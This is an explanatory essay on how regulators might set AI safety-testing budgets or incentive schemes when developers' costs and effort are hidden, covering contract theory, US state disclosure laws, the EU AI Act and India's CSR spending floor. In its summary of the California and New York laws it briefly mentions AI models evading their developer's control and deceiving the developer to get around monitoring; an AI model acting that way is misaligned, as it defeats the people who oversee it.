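# Regulating AI developers whose safety costs are hidden: mandated testing budgets and incentive schemes

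## What the regulator wants and cannot see

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) want the companies building the most capable systems to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, hold it back if it fails, train it to refuse harmful requests, and watch how people use it. This safety work takes money and time, and some developers need far more of both than others to get the same improvement. The regulator sees little of what the work costs or how hard a developer is trying. Economists call this problem regulation under asymmetric information, meaning that the firm knows relevant facts that the regulator does not. They worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, with telephone companies, power utilities and government suppliers in mind.

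A regulator can set a flat testing budget, which requires every developer to spend at least the same amount, or the same share of some base, on safety testing. Or it can build an incentive scheme that uses fees, rebates, liability for harm or a choice of contracts to reward developers for what outsiders can observe. The economist Roland Fryer explains in *The Economics of Regulating AI* that both approaches are hard because the regulator often cannot observe a developer's true costs, motives or day-to-day behaviour, and the developer knows this and acts strategically.

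### Why developers stop short

Developers do some safety work without any regulator because unsafe products lose customers, but they may not do enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the usual benchmark, which is that precaution is efficient when one more unit costs as much as it adds to social welfare. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the conclusion that insurance helps, but the benchmark is textbook economics.) A developer that considers only its profit stops earlier, when one more unit costs as much as it saves the developer.

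The gap between those two points is mostly harm to other people. A customer who gets bad legal advice from a chatbot can switch to a competitor, but a hospital that loses its records to an attacker using the same chatbot may never have been a customer. Trout therefore expects market pressure to help a fair amount in preventing accidents to a product's own buyers, and much less in preventing catastrophes that hit outsiders. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so it ignores damages beyond its assets. Safety research also has high upfront costs, and its results leak to rivals who paid nothing for them.

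Developers also race each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several developers who choose how much of their computing power to put into making models more capable. Two forces push them to go faster. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them have at stake, so each bears only part of the risk that its own speed adds. Each also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize by arriving early. In Gan's calibration, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on the share of computing power that goes to research, they would take 69 months. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if the risk at full speed is 75 percent,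 and 69 percent if that risk is 25 percent. The contest accounts for less of the gap if it is removed second, and averaging over both orders gives 65 and 44 percent. The inputs come from a scenario, and Gan presents them as illustrations, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

One of Gan's side results is important for designing a testing rule, though. Requiring every developer to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, up from 5 percent, would lower the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent, while the common rule on research shares would lower it to 4.1 percent. If the model is roughly right, rules about safety effort address part of the problem but do little to change the speed of development.

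Rivals do not always race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that face a shared danger, which depends on how far they are ahead of safety research. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and tied firms cannot sustain permanent joint restraint. When the hazard is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The game was stylised and the players were not companies, but the result suggests that a regulator should worry about the laggards at least as much as the leader.

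Competition can also increase investment in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that competing firms that build products on a model bought from a provider generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. They do so because accidents raise a firm's own costs and put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. The provider may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not capture all the value its safety work creates. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the result applies to cases like a travel agency's chatbot misstating cancellation terms, but does little to weaken the case for intervening where the damage would be enormous and would fall on third parties.

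### Cost type and safety effort

A developer's *cost type* is how expensive safety work is for that developer. It might depend on the skill of its staff, the testing tools it has already built, or the design of its models. The developer knows its cost type, at least roughly, before any rule exists, but the regulator does not. This leads to *adverse selection*, in which developers with low costs will claim to have high ones if the terms are easier for developers with high costs.

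*Safety effort* is the work a developer puts into making a system safe. The developer chooses it after the rule is in place, and outsiders cannot observe it directly. This creates *moral hazard*, because a developer that pays for effort and gets no credit for it will do less of it. The effort results in a *safety level*, which is the real reduction in expected harm.

Regulators who confuse hidden costs with hidden effort will choose the wrong remedy. When a developer's model does badly on safety, the reason may be that safety work is unusually expensive for that company, in which case a heavy penalty may drive it out of business. Or the developer may have barely tried, in which case leniency encourages every other developer to do the same. Inspections and rewards for good results discourage low effort, but they do not reveal what safety work costs. To learn that, a regulator needs a way to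 get developers to disclose their cost type, such as a set of contracts designed so that developers of each type prefer a different one.

Regulators currently have little information of either sort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test, evaluate and monitor emerging risks. It also notes that there are no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards.

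### Spending, scores and harm

Because the regulator cannot observe effort directly, it has to base a rule on something related to effort. The rule can be based on inputs, such as money, staff or hours of testing, as a flat testing budget is. It can also be based on measured results, such as the share of attempted attacks that a model withstands, or on actual harm, as in liability law, where the developer pays after something has gone wrong.

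Inputs are the easiest to count but the furthest from what the regulator cares about, since a developer can spend a great deal and achieve very little. Measured results are closer, but a test score is only an indicator of the safety level, and a developer may be able to raise the score without improving safety. A *flat standard*, which requires every developer to reach the same safety level whatever the cost, therefore depends in practice on how good the measurement is. Realised harm directly reflects what the regulator cares about, but it comes late, and a rare catastrophe may happen only once, after which correcting anyone's incentives is no longer useful.

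In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell names four considerations for choosing between rules set beforehand and liability imposed afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. His companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), models a case in which both instruments fall short. The regulator has too little information to set the right rule, and liability is too weak because some injurers never face a suit or cannot pay. Using both is generally better than relying on one. These considerations conflict for AI development. The developer knows far more than the regulator, which favors liability, but the harm from the worst accidents could exceed any company's assets, which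 favors rules set beforehand.

### Where the theory came from

In the past, regulators of monopolies often relied on rules of thumb. Under rate-of-return regulation, for instance, a utility could charge enough to cover its costs plus a permitted return on capital. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to that year's economics prize, explains that this gave the utility no real motive to keep costs down.

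In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) model a regulator who does not know a firm's costs. The firm reports its costs, and the regulator sets the price and the subsidy based on the report. Baron and Myerson derive the policy that is best for society, provided that the firm does not make a loss and has no incentive to misreport. The firm cannot change its costs, so the problem is pure adverse selection.

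Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, bring effort back into the model. A firm's realised cost is C = β − e, where β is its cost without effort (its type) and e is how much it saves by effort. The regulator observes C but not β or e. A firm that submits a bill for 10 may have started at 12 and saved 2, or started at 15 and saved 5. If the regulator refunds the whole bill, firms have no reason to save. If it pays a fixed price high enough to keep high-cost firms in business, low-cost firms make large profits at public expense. The best policy lies between these, with a lump sum plus a share of any cost overrun. Firms choose their own terms, and the most efficient firm picks a fixed price. Laffont and Tirole (1988) later summed up the result as a trade-off between getting firms to reveal information and getting them to produce efficiently.

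This does not carry over to AI unaltered. In the basic version of the 1986 model the government buys a single, well-defined item. It gets the item, and the open question is whether the item should have cost so much. With safety work, the regulator may be able to read the amount in the accounts and still have no idea what the money bought. The sign of the evidence changes too. A procurement officer treats a high bill as a hint of waste. A regulator enforcing a testing budget treats a high bill as compliance, so the developer has a reason to make the figure look large. (The accounts themselves may be wrong as well. Baron and Myerson's regulator sees nothing of the firm's costs and Laffont and Tirole's sees them perfectly, and real bookkeeping is somewhere in the middle.)

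The closest case in the older theory is a supplier whose quality nobody can verify. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, strong incentives to cut costs then lead the firm to cut quality. If buyers can judge quality before they buy, the regulator can reward the firm for its sales, because better quality increases sales. If buyers discover quality only later, rewarding sales does not work, and weaker incentives to cut costs are better. Safety towards third parties looks harder to regulate than either case, because the people at risk may never buy the product, so its sales are a poor measure of their safety.

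### An example with two developers

The following example illustrates the stakes with made-up numbers, in millions of dollars. Each unit of safety, q, is worth 12 to society. Reaching q costs the developer θq²/2 in total, so each further unit costs more than the last. The cost type θ is 1 or 2, with equal probability. For simplicity, the developer gets no private benefit from q and would choose zero if left alone, though a real developer would choose some safety.

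If the regulator could see everything, it would raise q until the cost of the next unit, θq, equaled its value, 12.

| | Low-cost developer (θ = 1) | High-cost developer (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient safety level q | 12 | 6 |
| Value to society, 12q | 144 | 72 |
| Cost to the developer, θq²/2 | 72 | 36 |
| Net gain | 72 | 36 |

The net gain averages 54 across the two equally likely types. No scheme can exceed that figure in this example, and a real one will achieve less. The developer for whom safety is cheap also spends twice as much as the other, because it is worth buying more safety where it costs less.

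To order this outcome, the regulator would have to know that a unit of safety is worth 12. That value is hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says evidence is lacking on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks. The regulator would also have to know θ, because ordering q = 12 from a high-cost developer (θ = 2) produces 144 of value at a cost of 144, for no net gain. Asking the developer does not help much, because one with θ = 1 can claim θ = 2, which reduces its order from 12 to 6 and its cost from 72 to 18.

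Finally, the regulator would have to see q itself. Suppose it sees only total spending. A low-cost developer that spends 18 reaches a safety level of q = 6, while a high-cost developer needs 36 to get there. Another low-cost developer could report 72, of which 54 is ordinary engineering relabeled as safety work, and also reach 6. The public is equally safe with all three, even though their reported spending differs.

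The regulator also has to keep developers in the market if it wants their products. A developer expects profit π from permission to deploy its system, before safety costs, and receives a payment t from the regulator (negative if the developer pays a fee). If leaving the market is worth zero, the developer stays only when π + t − θq²/2 is at least zero, a condition called the *participation constraint*. In procurement, the government has to satisfy this constraint with money. An AI regulator can also offer permission to deploy, so if π is large enough, it can require costly safety work without paying for any of it.

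How large π must be to keep a developer in the market depends on the rule. With the efficient orders in the table and no payments, the low-cost developer stays only if π is at least 72, while the high-cost developer needs only 36. Under a flat standard, the high-cost developer leaves first, because meeting any common q costs it exactly twice as much. In Tsoy's model, too, an overly strict minimum safety level can push the provider out of the market. However, Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study Baron and Myerson's problem with payments ruled out and show that excluding the highest-cost firms can be the regulator's best option.

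## What present AI laws let a regulator observe

The regulator cannot observe the safety level q, so it must first choose an observable proxy. The candidates below are ordered roughly from the developer's inputs to later outcomes.

| Quantity | Who produces the figure | Who can check it | How closely it follows the safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | The developer's accountants | A financial auditor for the total, a technical expert for what counts as safety | Loosely, because wasted money counts in full |
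| Computing power | The developer or its cloud provider | Anyone with the usage logs | Loosely. Training compute hints at how dangerous a model might be, but not at the precautions |
| Staff time | The developer, from job titles or timesheets | Inspectors who interview employees | Loosely. Hours are closer to effort than money is, but skill varies |
| Tests run | The developer or a hired evaluator | Anyone with the test logs | Moderately. A test can find a problem that nobody then fixes |
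| Test results | The developer or a hired evaluator | An evaluator who can repeat the test on the same model | More closely, if the test resembles the real danger |
| Audit findings | An auditor, usually one the developer pays | A regulator who can read the full report and the evidence behind it | It depends on whether the auditor examines the paperwork or the model |
| Reported incidents | The developer, sometimes victims or the public | Police, insurers, employees, journalists | Directly, but the cases are few and come late |

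The last column is based on how each figure is produced, not on measured correlations, so a reader could reasonably classify some rows differently.

Measuring the spending, computing power or staff time that goes into safety requires someone to decide what counts as safety. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it easier to sell, and the engineers who do it may spend the same week on ordinary quality problems. Gan's hypothetical rule that developers put 25 percent of their computing power into safety would need agreement on which parts of that work count.

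How far an evaluator can verify a developer's test results depends on access. An evaluator who receives only the scores can check the arithmetic. One who can run the model can repeat the test, and one who can also search the training data can look for signs that the developer trained the model on the test questions.

### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

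A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it responds if so, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

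SB 53 requires a developer to comply with a framework that the developer writes itself, and the regulator can check whether it does. The law does not name any test that a developer has to run or any score that a model has to reach. For example, a developer has to test every model for help with biological weapons only if its framework promises to do so.

Every specific promise in a framework is another one the developer can break, so a cautious lawyer will prefer vague promises. Customers, employees and the press may push for specific ones, but nothing in the statute encourages them. In the numerical example, a low-cost developer takes on costs of 72 if it commits to a safety level of 12, and costs of 18 if it commits to a level of 6. The law treats both commitments the same as long as the developer keeps them, so the regulator cannot infer a developer's cost type from its framework.

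Some information goes to the state but not to the public. Large frontier developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Developers can also redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, if they explain the redaction where possible and keep the full text for five years.

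The whistleblower rules are the part of SB 53 that comes closest to revealing safety effort. They protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who know whether a testing team had two weeks or two days. But the protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. Mediocre work within a vague framework might meet neither condition.

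New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, borrows most of its wording from California's law but tightens some requirements. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, and they must submit internal-use summaries quarterly unless the state office that receives them agrees to another schedule. The amended article has no section on whistleblowers.

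Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed Senate Bill 315. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because the big developers operate in all three states.

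| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
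| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The Illinois deadlines and audit date come from National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, and the Illinois penalties from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* gives the same $3 million ceiling. (Lawyers disagree about when some of the Illinois duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine dates the whistleblower rules to 2027 and National Law Review dates them to 2028.)

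The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. In both California and New York, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore have no theft to report under these provisions until someone was hurt, even if the stolen model were the most capable in the world. One category requires no injury and covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

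So the incident record will probably be close to empty. In an invented example, suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of a reportable incident each year and another has a 2 percent chance. The first would get through five years without an incident about 95 percent of the time, and the second about 90 percent. A regulator that sees five years without an incident therefore learns almost nothing about which developer it is dealing with. Reports of near misses would give it many more cases to learn from.

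The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. New York first planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but lawmakers cut both by 90 percent, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. In the numerical example, a low-cost developer that promises a safety level of 12 and then does nothing saves 72 and risks a fine of 1 per violation in California. The fine alone would not change the developer's decision, though a prosecutor might count several violations and the publicity could hurt more than the fine.

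Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalty clauses in the California and New York laws apply only to large frontier developers.

The state laws may also not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to a separate National Law Review analysis.

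### What the auditors will examine

The Illinois audit adds an outside check to a system that otherwise relies on developers' own accounts. According to National Law Review, the auditor reviews compliance with the safety framework, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full report, and the public receives a redacted summary. The bill also sets rules for the auditor's access and for record-keeping, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the version the legislature passed.

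In an audit of this kind, the auditor compares a developer's conduct with its framework, not with a safety level. The auditor can therefore detect that a developer skipped a test it promised, but not that its framework was weak to begin with. A developer with θ = 1 that promises q = 6 and delivers it should pass, even though society would gain from six more units.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits for a different reason. Its representative told a committee that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, CBS News reported. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

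TechNet's objection has merit when frameworks are vague. If a developer has promised "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has to decide what that means, and two competent auditors could disagree. A promise to run a named test before every release leaves much less room for opinion. Didech's answer works better for checking whether a company followed a procedure, which accounting firms know how to do, than for judging whether the procedure would detect a dangerous model, which takes other skills.

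California is trying to build up the auditing profession first. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess can pay them market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor with a reputation for harsh findings may still struggle to win the next contract.

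Developers do not have to hire one of these organizations, and their incentive to do so is a stronger position in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit for this reason, but one that worries mainly about a catastrophe whose damages would exceed its assets gains little from it.

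The companion law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can carry out audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The report has to cover:

- the results and the evidence for them
- suggested remedies for deficiencies, where appropriate
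- whether the company followed its internal safety standards, so far as these fall within the audit's scope
- what the auditor could not examine, including gaps in access.

Auditors cannot review systems they helped build, and nobody can work on a company's audit while negotiating for a job there. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

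AB 1405 is weak for a regulator trying to observe safety because it doesn't require auditors to send their reports to the state. An auditor must give the report to the company and keep the supporting documents for ten years. The agency can obtain information when it investigates a complaint about an auditor, but this is a narrower power than reading every report.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have come closer to measuring safety. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes two kinds of audit in that draft, one for compliance with the law and one against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition covers only the internal controls, processes and systems necessary for compliance. The timing is also awkward, because annual audits begin in Illinois on the day California's designation criteria are due, a year before California's registry has to exist.

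### Testing duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act regulates testing more directly. It imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to fall into this category. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and tampering.

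A European provider therefore cannot avoid testing by leaving it out of its framework. But the Act sets no passing score or minimum number of tests, so much depends on what the authorities accept as state of the art. A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail, including a written safety framework and a report on each model for the European Commission's AI Office.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents. If those are not enough to establish compliance, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. This lets a regulator produce its own test results, which none of the American laws above provides for. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion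 in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### Thresholds and budgets

None of these laws sets a safety budget. The American ones use revenue mainly to decide which companies to cover. The full set of duties applies to a company that has trained a large enough model and has more than $500 million in revenue, and a company with ten times that revenue has the same duties. But a testing budget set as a fixed share of revenue would rise as the company grew.

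The choice of threshold affects what the regulator can observe. National Law Review explains that the RAISE Act as first enacted identified large developers by their spending on computing power, which lawmakers later replaced with the revenue test. Spending on computing power gives some indication of how capable a developer's models might be, whereas revenue is a better measure of whether the company can afford to comply. Morrison Foerster notes that the change narrowed the group of companies with additional obligations.

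A start-up could raise billions and train a model with well over 10²⁶ operations before selling much. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, but not a framework or a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may be needed. It also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

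New York makes large developers share the cost of running the office that administers the RAISE Act, under section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The money funds the regulator's work, not the developers' own testing. The same section bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus whatever the developer owes towards the office's costs.

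None of the laws pays developers for safety, either. SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe and equitable AI, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and it offers frontier developers no reward for safer models. The European code of practice comes closest to requiring a budget. Companies that sign it commit to giving the people responsible for managing systemic risk adequate staff, money and computing power, but the code does not set an amount.

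The American laws do not require developers to report what they spend on safety or how many people work on it. A regulator could read every framework, risk summary and incident report these laws require and still not know whether a proposed testing budget was double or half what developers already spend.

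## Setting a flat testing budget

To set a flat testing budget, a regulator has to choose between a fixed sum and a share of some base. It also has to decide whether the rule applies to each model or each company, and which work counts as testing.

### A fixed sum or a share

A fixed sum is easy to state and check, but it burdens smaller developers more than larger ones. A $50 million requirement would take 10 percent of revenue from a developer that had just reached California's $500 million threshold, and 0.25 percent from one with revenue of $20 billion.

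A fixed sum also becomes outdated as a developer's computing power grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to research on aligning superintelligent AI, spread over four years (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The words "to date" fixed the amount pledged. If a developer's computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20 percent of the original stock would be 5 percent of the total after a year.

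A testing budget set as a percentage grows with the company, but the regulator has to choose what to take the percentage of. Revenue is hard to fake because auditors already check it, but it has little to do with how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up with a huge model and few customers would have to spend almost nothing on testing, while a conglomerate would have to spend a share of its advertising sales unless the rule counted only AI revenue. Profit is a worse base, because a developer that lost money every year would not have to spend anything.

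Research and development (R&D) spending is closer to the activity that creates the risk. Tying the testing budget to it also makes capability research more expensive, since each extra dollar of research raises the amount the developer must spend on testing. But a developer can lower that amount by classifying research as product engineering.

Computing power is harder to hide. Gan cites work showing that outsiders can detect and count it, and that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running a finished one for customers (inference). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computing power a project uses to develop the final system, so a developer could not report only its last training run. These methods help measure the bottom of the fraction, but the top is harder to measure because safety research can look much like capability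 research and may also advance capabilities.

### Models, companies and tests

A budget for each model would suit developers that run their main tests before a release, but the rule would have to define what counts as a new model. Two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), and *Practical Principles* notes that such models often, but not always, behave alike. Requiring a full budget for each would make the developer pay twice for nearly the same tests, while exempting updates would encourage developers to label new models as updates. The paper suggests regulating developers or "model families", and leaves the practical details to others.

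A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues for regulating companies, perhaps once their annual spending on AI R&D or computing power passes some amount. It does so partly because some dangers, such as the theft of a new training method or sabotage by an insider, are not tied to any one model. A company-wide budget can pay for work on these dangers and cover models that a developer uses internally but never releases. But the company decides how to divide the money, so it could test its flagship model thoroughly and the others barely at all. Requiring a small minimum for each model family would solve much of this problem.

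The regulator then needs to list what spending counts toward the budget. A narrow list, confined to tests for dangerous capabilities, is fairly easy to enforce. But under it developers get credit for finding faults and not for fixing them, so a developer short of its quota would do better to run another test than to repair what the last one found. A broad list lets developers spend the money where it is most useful, but it also lets them count work that has little to do with safety. Either list needs regular revision, because the regulator learns nothing from a test once every model passes it.

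### The call for one-third

The best-known proposal for a safety share dates from October 2023, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funding bodies to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into a list of technical problems and into "ensuring AI safety and ethical use" (*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, quoted from the version published in *Science* in May 2024). The group included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate. The paper came out a week before an international AI Safety Summit in Britain (Insurance Journal).

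Bengio and colleagues describe spending a third on safety as "comparable" to developers' funding for AI capabilities. The two amounts are comparable only if much of the other two-thirds goes to something other than capabilities.

They justify the call by pointing to the gap between spending on more powerful systems and spending on safer ones, and cite an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They argue that more computing power will not solve the open problems, so dedicated research needs funding, and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. This is a good argument for a large increase, but not for choosing a third over a fifth or a half, and the paper does not estimate what the extra money would buy. The publication count is also a poor guide to company spending, since companies need not publish their safety work.

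The proposal was also much broader than a testing budget. Tests for dangerous capabilities are one of many items on its list, which also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

The call asked companies and funders to move money voluntarily. The paper wanted governments to mandate other measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. California now requires both in some form, but none of the American or European laws described above requires a developer to spend a set share on safety. A federal blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) centers on minimum standards for safety frameworks, independent compliance checks, and federal visibility into models that developers use internally. Minimum shares are still proposed for computing power. Gan reports that in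 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed them for transparent safety research and for customers.

Any such rule leaves open where the resources come from, so a developer can comply without slowing capability research. Gan's reference developer puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers, so safety gets about 9 percent of the research total. The developer could raise that to a third by moving computing power from capability research to safety. This would slow capability research, leaving it with about 37 percent of all computing power, against 18 percent for safety. The developer could also comply by keeping capability research at 50 percent, raising safety to 25 percent and cutting the share used to serve customers from 45 to 25 percent.

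Gan finds that taking computing power from customers can work well. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the period of rapid progress, and the developer does more of the safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. Early work helps more because what researchers learn lowers every later risk. But taking the computing power from capability research requires a smaller sacrifice if the developer devotes more than about 64 percent of its computing power to research. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

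Gan also finds that little is lost by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works, provided that the research does not also speed up capabilities. This mildly supports a flat budget. The percentages come from a scenario built on judgments about risk, so they are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting outcomes.

### Equal spending and equal results

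The example with two developers lets us compare a flat budget with a flat standard. In that example, each unit of safety is worth 12, reaching safety level q costs θq²/2, and θ is 1 or 2 with equal probability.

Under a flat standard both developers reach the same q. The average θ is 1.5, so the average cost is 0.75q² and the average net gain is 12q − 0.75q². The average net gain is largest when 12 = 1.5q, which gives q = 8 and a gain of 96 − 48 = 48.

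Under a flat budget, both developers spend the same amount, B. The low-cost developer reaches q = √(2B) and the high-cost developer reaches q = √B. The average net gain is 6(√2 + 1)√B − B, which is largest when √B = 3(√2 + 1), or about 7.24. The best budget is therefore about 52.5, and the average net gain at that budget is also about 52.5.

| | Best flat standard | Best flat budget | Regulator knows θ |
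|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost developer spends | 32 | 52.5 | 72 |
| Low-cost developer reaches | q = 8 | q = 10.2 | q = 12 |
| High-cost developer spends | 64 | 52.5 | 36 |
| High-cost developer reaches | q = 8 | q = 7.2 | q = 6 |
| Average net gain | 48 | 52.5 | 54 |

Requiring equal spending here gives the public more safety for the same total cost than requiring equal results, because the low-cost developer gets more safety from the same money. Under the flat standard, the next unit of safety would cost the low-cost developer 8 and the high-cost developer 16. If the regulator shifted 16 of spending from the high-cost developer to the low-cost one, both would spend 48. The high-cost developer's safety would fall from 8 to about 6.9, while the low-cost developer's would rise from 8 to about 9.8.

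The budget also costs the high-cost developer less, 52.5 instead of 64. If that developer valued permission to deploy at 60, it would stay in the market under the budget but leave under the standard.

All of this assumes every dollar is well spent. The flat budget's lead is only 4.5, and it disappears if about 8 percent of the money goes to work that doesn't improve safety. The comparison also assumes a unit of safety is worth 12 wherever it occurs. If most of the harm came from the least safe developer, the standard's guaranteed 8 would look better than the budget's 7.2.

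### What Indian companies did under a spending floor

India has tried a spending floor on a large scale, though for charity and community projects. Section 135 of its Companies Act of 2013 applies to companies whose net worth, sales or profit exceeds a threshold. The profit threshold, which is usually the one that matters, is 50 million rupees, or about $770,000. These companies must spend at least 2 percent of their average profit over the past three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), or explain why they did not. *Beyond disclosure*, an analysis on the Indian School of Business's website, puts the expected scale at over 3,000 companies and about $2 billion.

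Dharmapala and Khanna (*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, 2016) compared companies above and below the thresholds from 2012 to 2015, the first year under the rule. The share of covered companies that spent anything on CSR rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. But most companies did not have to report CSR spending before 2015, and the study counts missing figures as zero, so part of the increase may be existing spending that companies had not previously reported.

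The data are better for the 100 largest companies, because India's securities regulator made them disclose their CSR spending a year earlier. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete data for 55 profitable ones.

| | 45 companies that spent under 2 percent in 2014 | 10 companies that spent 2 percent or more in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of profit, 2014 | 0.8 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Average share of profit, 2015 | 1.5 percent | 2.2 percent |
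| Total spending, 2014 | 14.1 billion rupees | 16.4 billion rupees |
| Total spending, 2015 | 22.6 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Total spending rose, but cuts by the ten leaders offset about 40 percent of the increase from everyone else. Spending varied widely in 2014 but clustered at 2 percent in 2015.

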